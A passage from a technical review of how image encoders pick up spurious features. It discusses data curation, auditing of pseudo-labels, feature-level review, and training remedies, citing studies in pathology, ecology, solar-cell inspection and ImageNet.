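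The slides yielded 1.25 billion small patches, far too many to look at individually. Dippel and colleagues described each patch by 36 simple measurements, such as the mean and spread of its colour channels, and used k-means to group the patches into 100 clusters. Pathologists looked at the clusters, discarded the irrelevant ones, merged the rest into nine kinds of tissue and decided how often each kind should appear in training. About 1.2 billion patches remained. Because the pathologists judged whole clusters, averaging 12.5 million patches each, they could remove a cluster of useless patches but not a thousand unusual patches inside a good cluster.

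Dippel and colleagues knew that stain and scanner differences can produce Clever Hans effects. They guarded against this mainly by changing the colours during training, rather than through the pathologists' review. For each view, they picked another patch at random and gave the view the colour statistics of that patch's slide, so a tumour from one laboratory could appear in the colours of another.

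On three public collections, linear probes using RudolfV averaged 91.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for Virchow, which was trained on more than a million slides. When Dippel and colleagues tested classifiers for cell types in lung cancer on slides from another laboratory, class-balanced accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.4% with RudolfV, compared with a fall from 74.4% to 68.2% with Phikon.

These results don't show how much the pathologists contributed. RudolfV also had varied slides and the colour changes, and it started from an encoder trained on everyday photographs. Dippel and colleagues left experiments that remove one ingredient at a time for later work. A small collection can also be enough for other reasons. Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) argue for much smaller training sets in general in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude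 less data*. RudolfV's successors have used more slides. Alber, Tietz and colleagues (2025) applied the RudolfV approach to 1.2 million slides from two institutions, and Aignostics trained *RudolfV 2* on 300,000.

### Letting a model rank the suspects

Reviewers can save time if the most suspicious images come first. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, developed a tool called SelfClean for this purpose. It trains an encoder, usually with DINO's method, on the very collection under review, including its faults. To find near duplicates, it then computes a distance for every pair of images:

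distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 when two representations point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. SelfClean ranks the closest pairs first.

To find off-topic images, SelfClean starts by treating every image as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are most alike. An X-ray in a collection of bird photographs has no close neighbours, so it joins the others late, and SelfClean ranks it near the top of the list. A third list covers images whose labels look wrong. People work down each list, confirming or rejecting the suspects, until real problems become rare.

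Gröger and colleagues estimate that the ranking reduces inspection effort by a factor of 5 to 50. They also tested it on four collections, looking for all three kinds of problem in each. In nine of the twelve tests, human experts confirmed significantly more problems among the 50 top-ranked images than among 50 random ones.

SelfClean can also run without human review, with a cut-off on the scores. In this mode, it estimated that near duplicates made up 14.8% of the skin-photograph collection Fitzpatrick17k, 5.4% of the skin collection ISIC-2019, and 3.9% of the lymph-node collection PatchCamelyon. The records for ISIC-2019 and PatchCamelyon didn't account for these duplicates. Off-topic images made up less than 1% of every collection for which Gröger and colleagues give a figure.

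Duplicates do the most harm when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because a classifier can then give the right answer by recognising the picture. When Gröger and colleagues removed suspect images from the Fitzpatrick17k test set, the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by 4.1 points. Removing them from the training set as well changed the score by only 0.1 points. Across five collections and two types of classifier, the typical effect of cleaning the training images ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.4. Cleaning therefore did more to correct the scores than to improve the classifiers. The experiment does not show whether an *encoder* would learn better features from clean images.

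SelfClean also looks for a different kind of fault. It searches for duplicates and off-topic images, and a bird on a dark background is neither. It is more likely to flag the exceptions. If nearly all the birds are on dark backgrounds, a white gull against a bright sky may look like an outlier, and deleting it would strengthen the link between birds and darkness. Gröger and colleagues warn that the flagged images may include valuable ones, such as those of rare diseases, and that a flag isn't automatically a reason to remove an image. For test sets, they recommend that people always confirm the flagged problems.

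### Filling the gaps and testing again

Once reviewers know which combinations are rare, they can look for more examples of them. In the example with two cameras, the team could make all four combinations equally common by discarding 800 of the 1,000 pictures. Keeping every picture would require 800 new ones, 400 with birds from camera B and 400 without birds from camera A. New pictures are expensive, but discarding 80% of a collection removes much of its variety. Changing the colours artificially, as in RudolfV, is cheaper but only covers differences that someone knows how to imitate. Balancing the data doesn't always solve the problem either, since an encoder can still drop a feature.

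The team then has to retrain the model and repeat the subgroup tests, preferably with pictures from a source that supplied no training data. The old and new training sets should be the same size. Otherwise, an improvement after adding 800 pictures might come from having more pictures rather than from which ones were chosen.

### Curation that hardly anyone sees

The largest encoders learn from so many pictures that people can look at only a tiny share. Siméoni and colleagues name collecting useful data from unlabelled collections as one obstacle they faced with DINOv3. They addressed this by selecting a large set of pictures with an automatic method that Vo and colleagues published in 2024, and mixing in a small amount of ImageNet. The ImageNet pictures reflect earlier human choices about which objects matter, but the rest of the selection depends mostly on an algorithm.

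Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, adapted the method to 350 million tiles from 37,096 slides. An existing encoder, UNI, first computes a representation of each tile, and k-means sorts the tiles into 3.5 million small clusters. K-means then groups the centres of these clusters into larger clusters, and repeats this until the fourth level has only 62. Common kinds of tile would dominate a single round of clustering, but each further round reduces their weight because it clusters only the centres.

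To choose N tiles, the method looks for a limit n that brings the following sum as close as possible to N:

min(n, s₁) + min(n, s₂) + … + min(n, sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the cluster sizes. Suppose three clusters contain 900 beach, 80 forest and 20 street photographs, and the target is 100 photographs. With a limit of 40 per cluster, the method takes 40, 40 and 20, whereas a random selection would contain about 90, 8 and 2. The method then divides each cluster's share among the smaller clusters inside it in the same way.

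The result depends on which images the encoder represents as similar. If gulls in bright scenes form their own cluster, the method will select more of them. If all bright photographs, with or without birds, form one cluster, the gulls will stay as rare within that cluster as before.

Chen and colleagues found that their clusters agreed only weakly overall with groupings based on measured properties of the cells (7.7%, where chance gives 0 and identical groupings give 100%). Of the properties they examined, cell colour and spatial arrangement corresponded best to the clusters. UNI's representation also encodes which hospital a tile came from, so some clusters may partly reflect the stain. Clustering by stain could be useful if it brought more varied stains into the training set, but nobody checked whether it did.

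The origin of the slides is also a problem, because GTEx, a large public collection, supplied healthy tissue, while TCGA supplied the cancer cases. About half of the top-level clusters contained mainly healthy GTEx tissue, and the two largest contained mainly TCGA tiles with cancer. The healthy-tissue clusters did include a few TCGA tiles without tumour cells, which suggests that UNI doesn't separate tiles by collection alone. Still, taking equal numbers from every cluster can't add cancer slides from GTEx, because it has none.

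### What reviewers and encoders overlook

When a model selects which images people review, it can miss whole categories of problem images. Gröger and colleagues added X-rays to a set of everyday photographs and used SelfClean with different encoders to find them. With an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, SelfClean ranked a random X-ray as more suspicious than a random photograph only 11.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a DINO encoder trained on the contaminated set itself, the figure was 98.4%.

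The augmentations used to train the encoder also affect which problems the search finds. Gröger and colleagues scored how early the real problems appeared in each list, with 100% meaning that they all came first. When they trained DINO without its changes of colour and size, the score for off-topic images fell from 27.4% to 4.2%, but the score for near duplicates rose from 47.1% to 67.2%. No single encoder was best for every type of problem, so it is safer to search with more than one and to include simple measurements such as brightness.

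People can spot obvious spurious features but may miss subtle ones. A reviewer would notice a logo or a ruler beside a skin lesion, but probably not the fine grain that misled the factory detector. Software often shrinks pictures for display, which can remove such detail. The traces of file compression that Stojnić and colleagues studied are also too faint to see. In pathology, a reviewer can tell a purple slide from a pink one, but may miss the differences between hospitals that remain after stain normalisation.

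Luo, Myers and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in astronomy. In *A Semi-Supervised Learning Method for the Identification of Bad Exposures*, they used a DINOv2 encoder and a nearest-neighbour classifier to search new telescope images for faults such as clouds and scattered light, then checked the 780 flagged exposures by eye. They note that some common faults are hard for people to see, including problems with how the telescope spreads a star's light. Ordinary measurement software usually detects these starlight problems. Astronomers also tend to adjust an image's contrast before inspecting it, which can affect their judgement.

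Reviewers who check only the flagged images can find false alarms but not the faults that the model missed. To estimate how many it missed, they also have to examine a random sample of the images that it passed. For features that people can't see, reviewers need measurements instead, such as the strength of different frequencies or the accuracy of a probe that predicts which camera took the image.

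### The missing comparison

The most direct test of human review would be to train the same encoder twice, once on images that people had reviewed and once on an equally large unreviewed selection from the same collection, and then compare how much each version relies on a known spurious feature. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing human review. They trained the same type of encoder for the same number of steps on all the tiles, on a tenth of them balanced by human-made categories, and on a tenth balanced by the automatic clusters. The human-made categories were 266 combinations of tissue type and diagnosis from the slides' records. For each balanced set, they filled the training batches either at random or with equal numbers of tiles from each category or cluster. The table shows average balanced accuracy on eight tasks with small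 images and the average score on nine tasks with whole slides, where guessing gives 50.

| Training tiles | Batches | Small images | Whole slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random | 79.9% | 82.6 |
| Human-made categories | Random | 78.9% | 81.8 |
| Human-made categories | Equal numbers | 80.8% | 82.8 |
| Automatic clusters | Random | 79.8% | 81.5 |
| Automatic clusters | Equal numbers | 82.0% | 83.3 |

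With random batches, both kinds of selection did slightly worse than training on all the tiles. They helped only when every batch contained equal numbers from each category or cluster. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for balanced batches drawn from all the tiles, so the gain might come from the balancing alone.

The automatic clusters outperformed the human-made categories, but this didn't compare an algorithm with a human reviewer, because the categories describe whole slides and nobody looked at the individual tiles. The clusters also benefited from UNI, which had already learned from 100,000 slides. The tests measured only how well each encoder performed its tasks, so the scores don't show which one relies less on which hospital a slide came from.

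## How does human review of automatically produced labels help?

A well-chosen collection can still end up with bad labels if an algorithm supplies them. Usually, an encoder groups the images, someone looks at a few from each group and names it, and a second model learns to predict the names. In segmentation, an algorithm outlines regions and the second model learns to draw the outlines. Each step treats the previous result as correct, so an early mistake becomes a pseudo-label that the second model learns to reproduce.

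### From a dark group to a "bird" label

Suppose a collection has 5,000 images with birds, 90% of them dark, and 5,000 without birds, 10% of them dark. An algorithm splits them into two groups by brightness, as methods that compare pixels tend to do when the background affects the comparison more than the object does. The dark group then contains 4,500 images with birds and 500 without. Someone who looks at 20 of its images will see birds in about 18 and reasonably name the group "bird". The light group, with 4,500 empty scenes and 500 images with birds, becomes "no bird". These labels are 90% correct, which seems good for so little work.

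The second model can match every label by responding only to darkness. If it does, its score depends on the test. The table compares this darkness detector with a perfect bird detector.

| Test set | Darkness detector | Perfect bird detector |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by the same brightness rule | 100% | 90% |
| Labelled by people | 90% | 100% |
| Labelled by people, four subgroups equally common | 50% | 100% |

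The first test ranks the worse of the two models higher, so a team that relied on it would discard the better one. Human labels correct the ranking, but only the balanced test shows that the darkness detector performs no better than chance.

### Which errors can a second model correct?

A model is sometimes more accurate than the automatically produced labels it learned from. Zhang, Imirzian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from algorithm-generated pseudo-annotations for detecting ants in videos*, used 82 night-time videos from a tropical rainforest. The background hardly changed, so they treated anything that moved as an ant. An algorithm computed the average and standard deviation of each pixel's values across the video, then marked the pixel in every frame where its value was more than 2.5 standard deviations from that average. They trained a network on these marks and tested it on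 17 videos in which people had marked the ants.

Only 28% of the algorithm's detections were ants, compared with 72% of the network's. The network found slightly fewer of the ants, 73% compared with the algorithm's 78%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the kind of error. When the wind moves a leaf, the algorithm labels it as an ant in some frames and as background in the rest. The network applies the same filters to every frame, so it can't easily give nearly identical leaves different labels. If the algorithm labels a leaf as an ant in 10% of frames, the network's best estimate is a 10% chance of an ant, so it classifies the leaf as background. But another small insect moves whenever an ant would, so the algorithm labels it as an ant every time and the network learns to do the same. Zhang and colleagues call such consistent mistakes systematic errors.

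The mistake in the bird example is systematic. Every light image with a bird has the label "no bird", so the network is never trained on a similar image with the right label. Training it for longer would only make it follow the brightness rule more closely.

A network can repair a consistent flaw in its training labels if the flaw affects only some of them. In *Artificial intelligence reveals environmental constraints on colour diversity in insects*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had to remove the backgrounds from 23,194 photographs of moths. They used an algorithm that divided each picture's pixels into two groups by colour and position. White spots on a wing matched the white background and left holes in the mask, and white or transparent wings were partly missing. They filled the holes by keeping only the outer outline, then trained a network on the masks. The network restored missing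 wings by learning the usual shape of a moth. This probably worked because the masks of darker moths were complete.

These flaws could have affected the study's results, since it compared the colours of moths at different elevations. Without their white wings, pale moths would have measured darker than they were.

Another approach is to label the images in several ways and take a vote. If three methods each mislabel 10% of images independently, the majority is wrong for only 2.8%. But if all three mislabel the same images, the majority is still wrong for 10%. *Detection-Guided ROI-Constrained Diffusion for Weakly Supervised White Blood Cell Segmentation* combined masks from four procedures by majority vote. Three of the procedures worked mainly from brightness or colour, so an unusually pale cell could cause errors in most of the masks at once. The researchers used expert-drawn masks only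 to assess quality, and fixed the voting procedure before producing the full set of training masks. The expert masks could therefore reveal errors that the four procedures shared.

The ant study doesn't show that a second source of labels corrects systematic errors. Its best result without human labels, an F1 score of 0.77, came from combining two networks trained on the same algorithm's marks. Either network alone scored 0.72, and combinations that used a second, less precise algorithm scored 0.75 and 0.76.

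A small number of human labels helped more. When people labelled 10% of the training images and the algorithm labelled the rest, the F1 score was 0.81, the same as with human labels for all 18,160 images. With 2% human labels, it was 0.78. Zhang and colleagues gave this network a separate output for each source of labels because people and the algorithm mark ants differently. With a single output, the F1 score was 0.79 with 10% human labels and 0.76 with 2%.

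### How many labels should people check?

In the bird example, birds on light backgrounds make up 5% of the images. The chance that n random images include none of them is 0.95ⁿ. In general, if a share q of the images belongs to the subgroup, a reviewer who wants to see at least one with probability c has to check

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q)

images. With q = 0.05 and c = 0.95, the formula gives 58.4, so the reviewer needs 59 images.

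Someone who finds one gull on a bright sky labelled "no bird" may correct it and move on. Reviewers need more examples to discover that the labels are wrong for the whole subgroup. A random sample of 200 images would contain about 90 dark birds, 90 light empty scenes, 10 light birds and 10 dark empty scenes. If all 10 light birds are mislabelled, up to 26% of the labels in that subgroup could still be right (at 95% confidence). Checking 50 images from each of the four subgroups also takes 200 checks, but if all 50 light birds are mislabelled, at most about 6% of that subgroup's labels are right. A random sample would need about 1,000 images to include 50 light birds.

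Reviewers don't know in advance which light images contain birds, and the pseudo-labels don't help because here they only record brightness. Checking only the light images raises the share of light birds from 5% to 10%, so 29 checks give a 95% chance of seeing one. To find them faster, reviewers need another clue, such as captions or a different model's scores. But they will then mostly find birds that the captions mention or the other model recognises, and the labels of the remaining birds may be worse.

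Checking simple image properties also helps. A table of pseudo-labels against brightness would show that no bright image is labeled "bird", which should make the team suspicious.

### Rejecting, choosing and correcting

The quickest way to review a proposed label is to accept or reject it, but this can strengthen a shortcut. If reviewers reject all 1,000 wrong labels in the bird example and discard those images, the remaining 9,000 labels are correct, but every bird is dark and every empty scene is light. A model can then reach 100% accuracy from brightness alone. Correcting the labels instead would keep 500 light birds and 500 dark empty scenes, so a model would have to learn something about birds to score above 90%.

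Automatic filters carry the same risk. *DatUS^2* (2024) trains a second network on masks derived from a self-supervised encoder, to fill gaps and smooth uneven edges. Before this training, it drops any mask in which most pixels belong to one class. This removes masks that fail to separate anything, but it could also remove a good mask of a distant gull under a wide sky.

Rejecting faulty labels would have been especially harmful for the images in *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025), which show many insects and other arthropods on a white background. An algorithm made the first masks by grouping neighbouring pixels darker than 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It often merged animals that lay close together, and it left out pale or translucent parts, such as wings, and thin parts, such as legs and antennae. Most of the masks needed some correction,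 so rejecting the faulty ones would have left a much smaller collection, probably dominated by dark, compact animals lying on their own.

Annotators therefore corrected the masks with an AI-assisted drawing tool. This required only basic knowledge of arthropod anatomy, so experts were needed only to name the animals. To help them, *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* limited the suggested names to groups that DNA analysis had confirmed in the same sample. Unlike an image model's suggestions, the DNA results can't be affected by a shadow or a pale wing.

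Choosing among several automatically produced masks takes less work than redrawing them. Wu and colleagues selected the best mask by hand for each of their moth photographs. They don't report how much this improved the masks, and choosing can't fix a fault that every candidate shares.

When there are too many masks to check individually, people can check a few from each cluster of similar masks, much as they can with clustered heatmaps. In *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation* (2021), a model trained on a small hand-labelled set draws masks on a large unlabelled one. An algorithm arranges similar masks in a tree of clusters and selects the clusters likely to contain good masks. Annotators then judge a few masks from each selected cluster, and their verdict applies to the whole cluster.

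The savings depend on how uniform the clusters are. If 50 of the 1,000 masks in a cluster are wrong, a team that checks ten at random will miss all 50 about 60% of the time and accept the cluster with its errors.

### Dark areas on solar cells

An experiment on solar cells shows that expert labels aren't always better for training. The cells glow when a current passes through them, and damaged areas look darker. In *Anomaly Detection and Automatic Labeling for Solar Cell Quality Inspection*, Balzategui, Eciolaza and Maestro-Watson (2021) trained an anomaly detector on intact cells only. It works like the brain-scan detectors that rebuild images, and the pixels it marks form the mask. The researchers then trained two networks of the same type on the same defective cells, one with these automatic masks and the other with masks drawn by experts. The test set had 75 defective and 375 intact cells.

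| Training masks | Defective cells found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) | Intact cells passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by experts | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Automatic | 93% | 81% | 95% |

With the automatic masks, the network found about 10 more defective cells than with the expert masks, but raised roughly 15 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious each type of error is and how common defects are. If one cell in 100 were defective and the network's recall and specificity stayed the same, about 45% of alarms would be correct with the expert masks and 16% with the automatic ones.

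The difference comes partly from what each mask includes. Experts marked only the defect, whereas the automatic masks often included the dark area around it. The experts left this area out because it is a consequence of the defect and not part of it, but it doesn't occur in intact cells, so it is useful evidence of damage. In some examples, the network trained on automatic masks also found breaks and bad soldering, which it wasn't trained to detect. However, it marked black spots that were only impurities, and this caused some of the false alarms.

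The way Balzategui and colleagues counted defective cells may explain another part of the difference. They treated a cell as defective if the network marked more than 20 of its pixels. A network that has learned to mark larger areas will pass this limit more often, on both defective and intact cells. Comparing the two networks at several limits would show whether the automatic masks made the network better at recognising defects or only more likely to label any cell defective.

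### Judging features instead of images

Reviewers can also judge the features that a trained classifier uses. This takes far fewer judgements than checking every image, and it can reveal a shortcut even when all the labels are correct. Two large studies did this for supervised ImageNet classifiers. The approach should also work for a second model trained on pseudo-labels, since it also computes a score for each class.

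Singla and Feizi (2021), in *SALIENT IMAGENET*, examined single neurons in the layer just before the class scores. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they selected the five neurons that contributed most to the class score on average. Five crowd workers then judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, after viewing the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to activate it even more.

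The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. The neurons ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so looking at more than five would probably have revealed more problems.

Singla and Feizi then applied each verdict to the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most. To check this step, they asked workers to compare the top five of the 65 with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, the majority said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups. This supports extending the verdict from 5 images to 65, but it doesn't test whether the original verdict was right.

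The highlighted regions made it possible to measure how much an ordinary classifier relied on each feature. The classifier recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, whereas adding noise to the bird itself lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked at combinations of neurons instead. They applied principal component analysis to the neurons' contributions to a class score. This splits the score for an image x into

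score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

where each α is the contribution of one component. For hummingbirds, one component responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images of that class.

For every ImageNet class, a machine learning researcher looked at ten components. Each came with five training images, heatmaps and a picture generated from plain grey to activate the component. A component counted as spurious only if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, and the images and heatmaps were consistent with this. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second reviewer removed 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second reviewer looked only at the 337, so any spurious components the first had missed were not added.

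To confirm that these features could mislead a classifier on their own, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show the feature without the object. Several classifiers identified feeders as hummingbirds, even when only bees were on them. The test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the object was absent, and at least two of four chosen classifiers had to identify it anyway. The second requirement may make those four classifiers look somewhat worse than others on this set.

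They also proposed a repair, SpuFix, which needs neither new labels nor retraining. It subtracts the positive contributions of the components that the reviewers judged spurious:

corrected score = score − sum of max(α, 0) over the spurious components

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 3 for "bee" and 6 for "hummingbird", with 4 of those 6 points coming from the feeder. The correction removes those 4 points, so "hummingbird" scores 2 and the classifier predicts "bee". For other classifiers, SpuFix finds the direction in their features that best matches each spurious component.

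The table shows some of the results. The spurious score is the probability that the classifier gives a higher class probability to a real photograph of the class than to one showing only the spurious feature, averaged over 100 classes. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy, before and after | Spurious score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used to find the features | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
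| ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, trained only on ImageNet | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ViT-L, built on CLIP | 88.2%, 88.2% | 0.912, 0.914 |

SpuFix helped most on the network in which the reviewers had found the features. Stronger classifiers gained little from it, but they lost almost no accuracy. Classifiers built on CLIP or on self-supervised pretraining didn't have better spurious scores than those pretrained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet. All of them also learned from ImageNet labels, so this comparison doesn't show whether the pretraining or the labels caused their reliance on spurious features.

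Singla and Feizi warn that this kind of review may miss features that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. Overall darkness is another such feature, though a reviewer might notice it if all the images that most activate the "bird" feature are dark.

### When the reviewer follows the suggestion

Reviewers may accept a proposed label even when they would have chosen a different one on their own, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose this bias leads reviewers to accept 30% of the wrong labels in the bird example. After the review, 97% of all labels are correct, but 30% of the birds on light backgrounds are still labeled "no bird".

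A team can measure how much suggested labels influence reviewers by hiding them for a random subset of the images. If reviewers find birds in 10% of the light images without suggestions but in only 7% of those marked "no bird", the suggestions are probably influencing them. Distinguishing this difference from chance takes well over 1,000 images of each kind. Planting about 100 wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers catch takes less work.

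The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, especially when another model does the checking. In the bird example, a verifier that relies on brightness would accept every label, and the team might take this agreement as confirmation. If the team tested the verifier by mislabelling random images, it would catch 90% of these planted errors, because most would be dark birds labelled "no bird" or light empty scenes labelled "bird". But it would catch none of the errors that the brightness rule had made. To expose the problem, the team would have to plant light birds labelled "no bird".

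### A review protocol

For the bird collection, a team could start by writing down what counts as a bird. The rule should cover shadows, reflections, nests and birds partly outside the frame, and should allow the answer "unclear". If the labels are masks, it should also define whether surrounding areas belong to the object. Without such a rule, two careful annotators could mask the dark areas on solar cells differently and both be right.

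Next, people label about 2,400 random images without seeing any machine suggestions. Two people independently label some of the same images, so the team can find where the rule is unclear. Half of the images become a test set that nobody uses for training or for choosing a model. The team uses the other half to check the pseudo-labels. That half should contain about 60 birds on light backgrounds, about 60 empty dark scenes, and many more images from the two common subgroups.

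The team records which algorithm proposed each label, whether a person reviewed it and whether that person changed it. If someone later finds that one version of the algorithm relied on brightness, the team can retrieve all the labels it produced, including those that reviewers accepted.

The team then compares the pseudo-labels with the human labels separately for each subgroup. It should decide in advance when to stop. For example, it could accept a subgroup if 59 random images from it contain no errors. If 5% or more of the subgroup's labels were wrong, a sample that size would contain no errors at most 5% of the time. A rule that allows one error needs 93 images for the same assurance.

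In the example, the light birds fail at the first image. Correcting only the errors in the sample would leave hundreds of others, so the team should have people relabel all 5,000 light images. At three seconds each, this takes about four hours. The dark images also fail, because all the empty dark scenes are labeled "bird", so people should relabel all the dark images too.

After the corrections, the team checks a new random sample instead of extending the old one until it passes. Repeated checks need a larger sample because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. If 5% of the labels are still wrong, each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 14%.

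## What can be done when the data cannot be cleaned?

A collection may be too large to review, it may contain none of the rare combinations, or the user may have the trained encoder but not its training images. The remaining options are to change how images are sampled during training, change the encoder, or change the classifier built on it.

### How augmentation connects subgroups

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to augmentation. A random crop can leave the bird out of a dark photograph, so that it looks like a dark empty scene, but cropping rarely makes a dark scene look light. Matching the views therefore draws together two subgroups, dark photographs with a bird and dark photographs without one.

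The four subgroups are dark birds, light birds, dark empty scenes and light empty scenes. *Spurious connectivity* measures how easily augmentation changes an image's class but not its brightness. *Invariant connectivity* measures how easily it changes the brightness but not the class. Augmentation can also change both at once.

Hamidieh and colleagues analyse a contrastive loss that is easier to study than InfoNCE. Let S be the spurious connectivity, I the invariant connectivity, O the connectivity between diagonal corners and W the connectivity within a subgroup. If all four subgroups are the same size, the best representation places them at the corners of a rectangle, whose sides are proportional to

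dark to light: √(W + S − I − O)

bird to no bird: √(W + I − S − O)

With the invented values W = 11, S = 8, I = 2 and O = 1, the square roots are 4 and 2, so changing the brightness moves an image twice as far as adding or removing a bird. A classifier fitted only to dark birds and light empty scenes would label a light bird "no bird", because the light bird is nearer to the light empty scenes than to the dark birds. A classifier fitted to all four combinations of brightness and bird could still separate the birds perfectly, so in this model the shortcut also requires unbalanced labelled data.

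To estimate connectivity in real images, the researchers trained linear classifiers on CLIP's representations to tell pairs of subgroups apart, then tested them on augmented images. A higher error rate suggests that augmentation makes the two subgroups harder to distinguish. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for subgroups that shared a background and 11.2% for those that shared a type of bird. The order was the same on the other three data sets measured, though the gap was small on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs (16.3% against 13.6%). Some of these errors may have nothing to do with augmentation, because two types of bird may be harder to tell apart from CLIP's representations than land and water are.

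### Balancing and pruning during pretraining

If augmentation creates the links, making the subgroups equally common may not remove them. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by training SimSiam encoders from scratch on five data sets. They equalised the subgroups by either discarding images from the common ones or repeating images from the rare ones. In every case, they fitted the final classifier to balanced data.

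They also tested a remedy, LateTVG, which leaves the images unchanged and varies the views inside the network. One view passes through the normal encoder and the other through a copy whose last few layers are pruned, meaning their smallest weights are set to zero. Training makes the two outputs more similar. They reasoned that easy features tend to sit in the last layers, so the encoder would have to find features that survive the pruning. The table shows accuracy in the worst subgroup, with the pruning figures averaged over the five best settings.

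| Data set (intended feature, spurious feature) | Original data | Equal subgroups, by discarding | Equal subgroups, by repeating | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 77.5% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit, its colour) | 80.7% | 70.1% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 42.3% | 46.2% | 45.1% | 60.3% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 (object, colour of added lines) | 43.4% | 29.0% | 24.1% | 54.6% |
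| Waterbirds (type of bird, background) | 48.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

Making the subgroups equal in size by discarding images improved results modestly on CelebA and MetaShift, had no real effect on Waterbirds, and made results considerably worse on the other two datasets. Some of the harm may come from having fewer images to learn from.

Pruning helped on four of the five datasets, but on Waterbirds it raised accuracy on the worst subgroup only to about the level of guessing. The paper's headline results, which come from the best single setting, are higher. Among these, the MetaShift result is hard to interpret because the reported worst-subgroup accuracy (79.6%) exceeds the reported average (70.1%), which is impossible for a single model on one test set.

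Like implicit feature modification, LateTVG needs no labels for training, and its pruning adds little computation. But it requires retraining the encoder, and choosing the best setting by worst-subgroup accuracy requires subgroup labels.

It may also weaken the encoder in general. On 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious features, accuracy fell from 79.5% to between 78.0% and 68.4%, depending on the setting. On the same classes with the object greyed out, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 61.6% to between 59.5% and 50.7%. The researchers take this second drop as a sign that the encoder relied less on the background. But the gap between normal and greyed-out images stayed at about 18 points, and it grew slightly when they covered the object with copies of its surroundings, so the evidence for a selective effect is mixed.

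### Sampling slowly learned images more often

Equalising subgroups requires knowing which subgroup each image belongs to. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use learning speed as a substitute for this information. They found that SimCLR matched the two views of an image sooner when the image followed the spurious correlation than when it went against it. In the bird collection, light birds and dark empty scenes would be learned more slowly.

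Their method tracks a running average, s, of the similarity between each image's two views. After a warm-up period, it samples images in proportion to the weight

max(0, s\* − γ(s − s\*))

where s\* is a threshold chosen from the low end of the scores and γ controls how strongly the method favours slow images. With s\* = 0.6 and γ = 2, an image with a score of 0.4 has a weight of 1.0 and one with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2, so training uses the first five times as often. An image with a score of 0.9 drops out until its score falls.

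Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the type of which usually matched the object class. They trained the final classifier on the same correlated data, which is harder than training it on balanced data, as Hamidieh and colleagues did. When 95% of the images followed the correlation, accuracy on balanced test images rose from 44.1% to 48.0%. When 99.5% did, it rose only from 23.0% to 24.2%. The training method mattered more. At 95%, DINO reached 52.8% without the special sampling and 54.7% with it.

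Gains on real images were also small. In CelebA, only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. The classifier found 38.9% of the blond men, up from 37.2%. On chest X-rays of patients over 90, it recognised 34.8% of the scans without findings, up from 31.6%.

This method needs no human labels for the sampling, but it assumes that the model learns spurious features first and that the images it learns slowly are the useful exceptions. The model can also learn an image slowly because the image is blurred or because its two crops show unrelated things, and the method will then give more weight to a bad image. If the collection has no light birds, the method has none to sample more often.

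Qiang and colleagues fill each batch with images that share an estimated hidden factor, and they report larger gains on ordinary photographs. Their sampling raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet from 70.5% to 73.7% for SimCLR and from 73.9% to 76.0% for DINO. These are overall accuracies, so the rarest subgroups may not have benefited. The computation needed for matching grows with the square of the number of images, so ten times as many images require about a hundred times as much computation.

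### Refitting the final classifier

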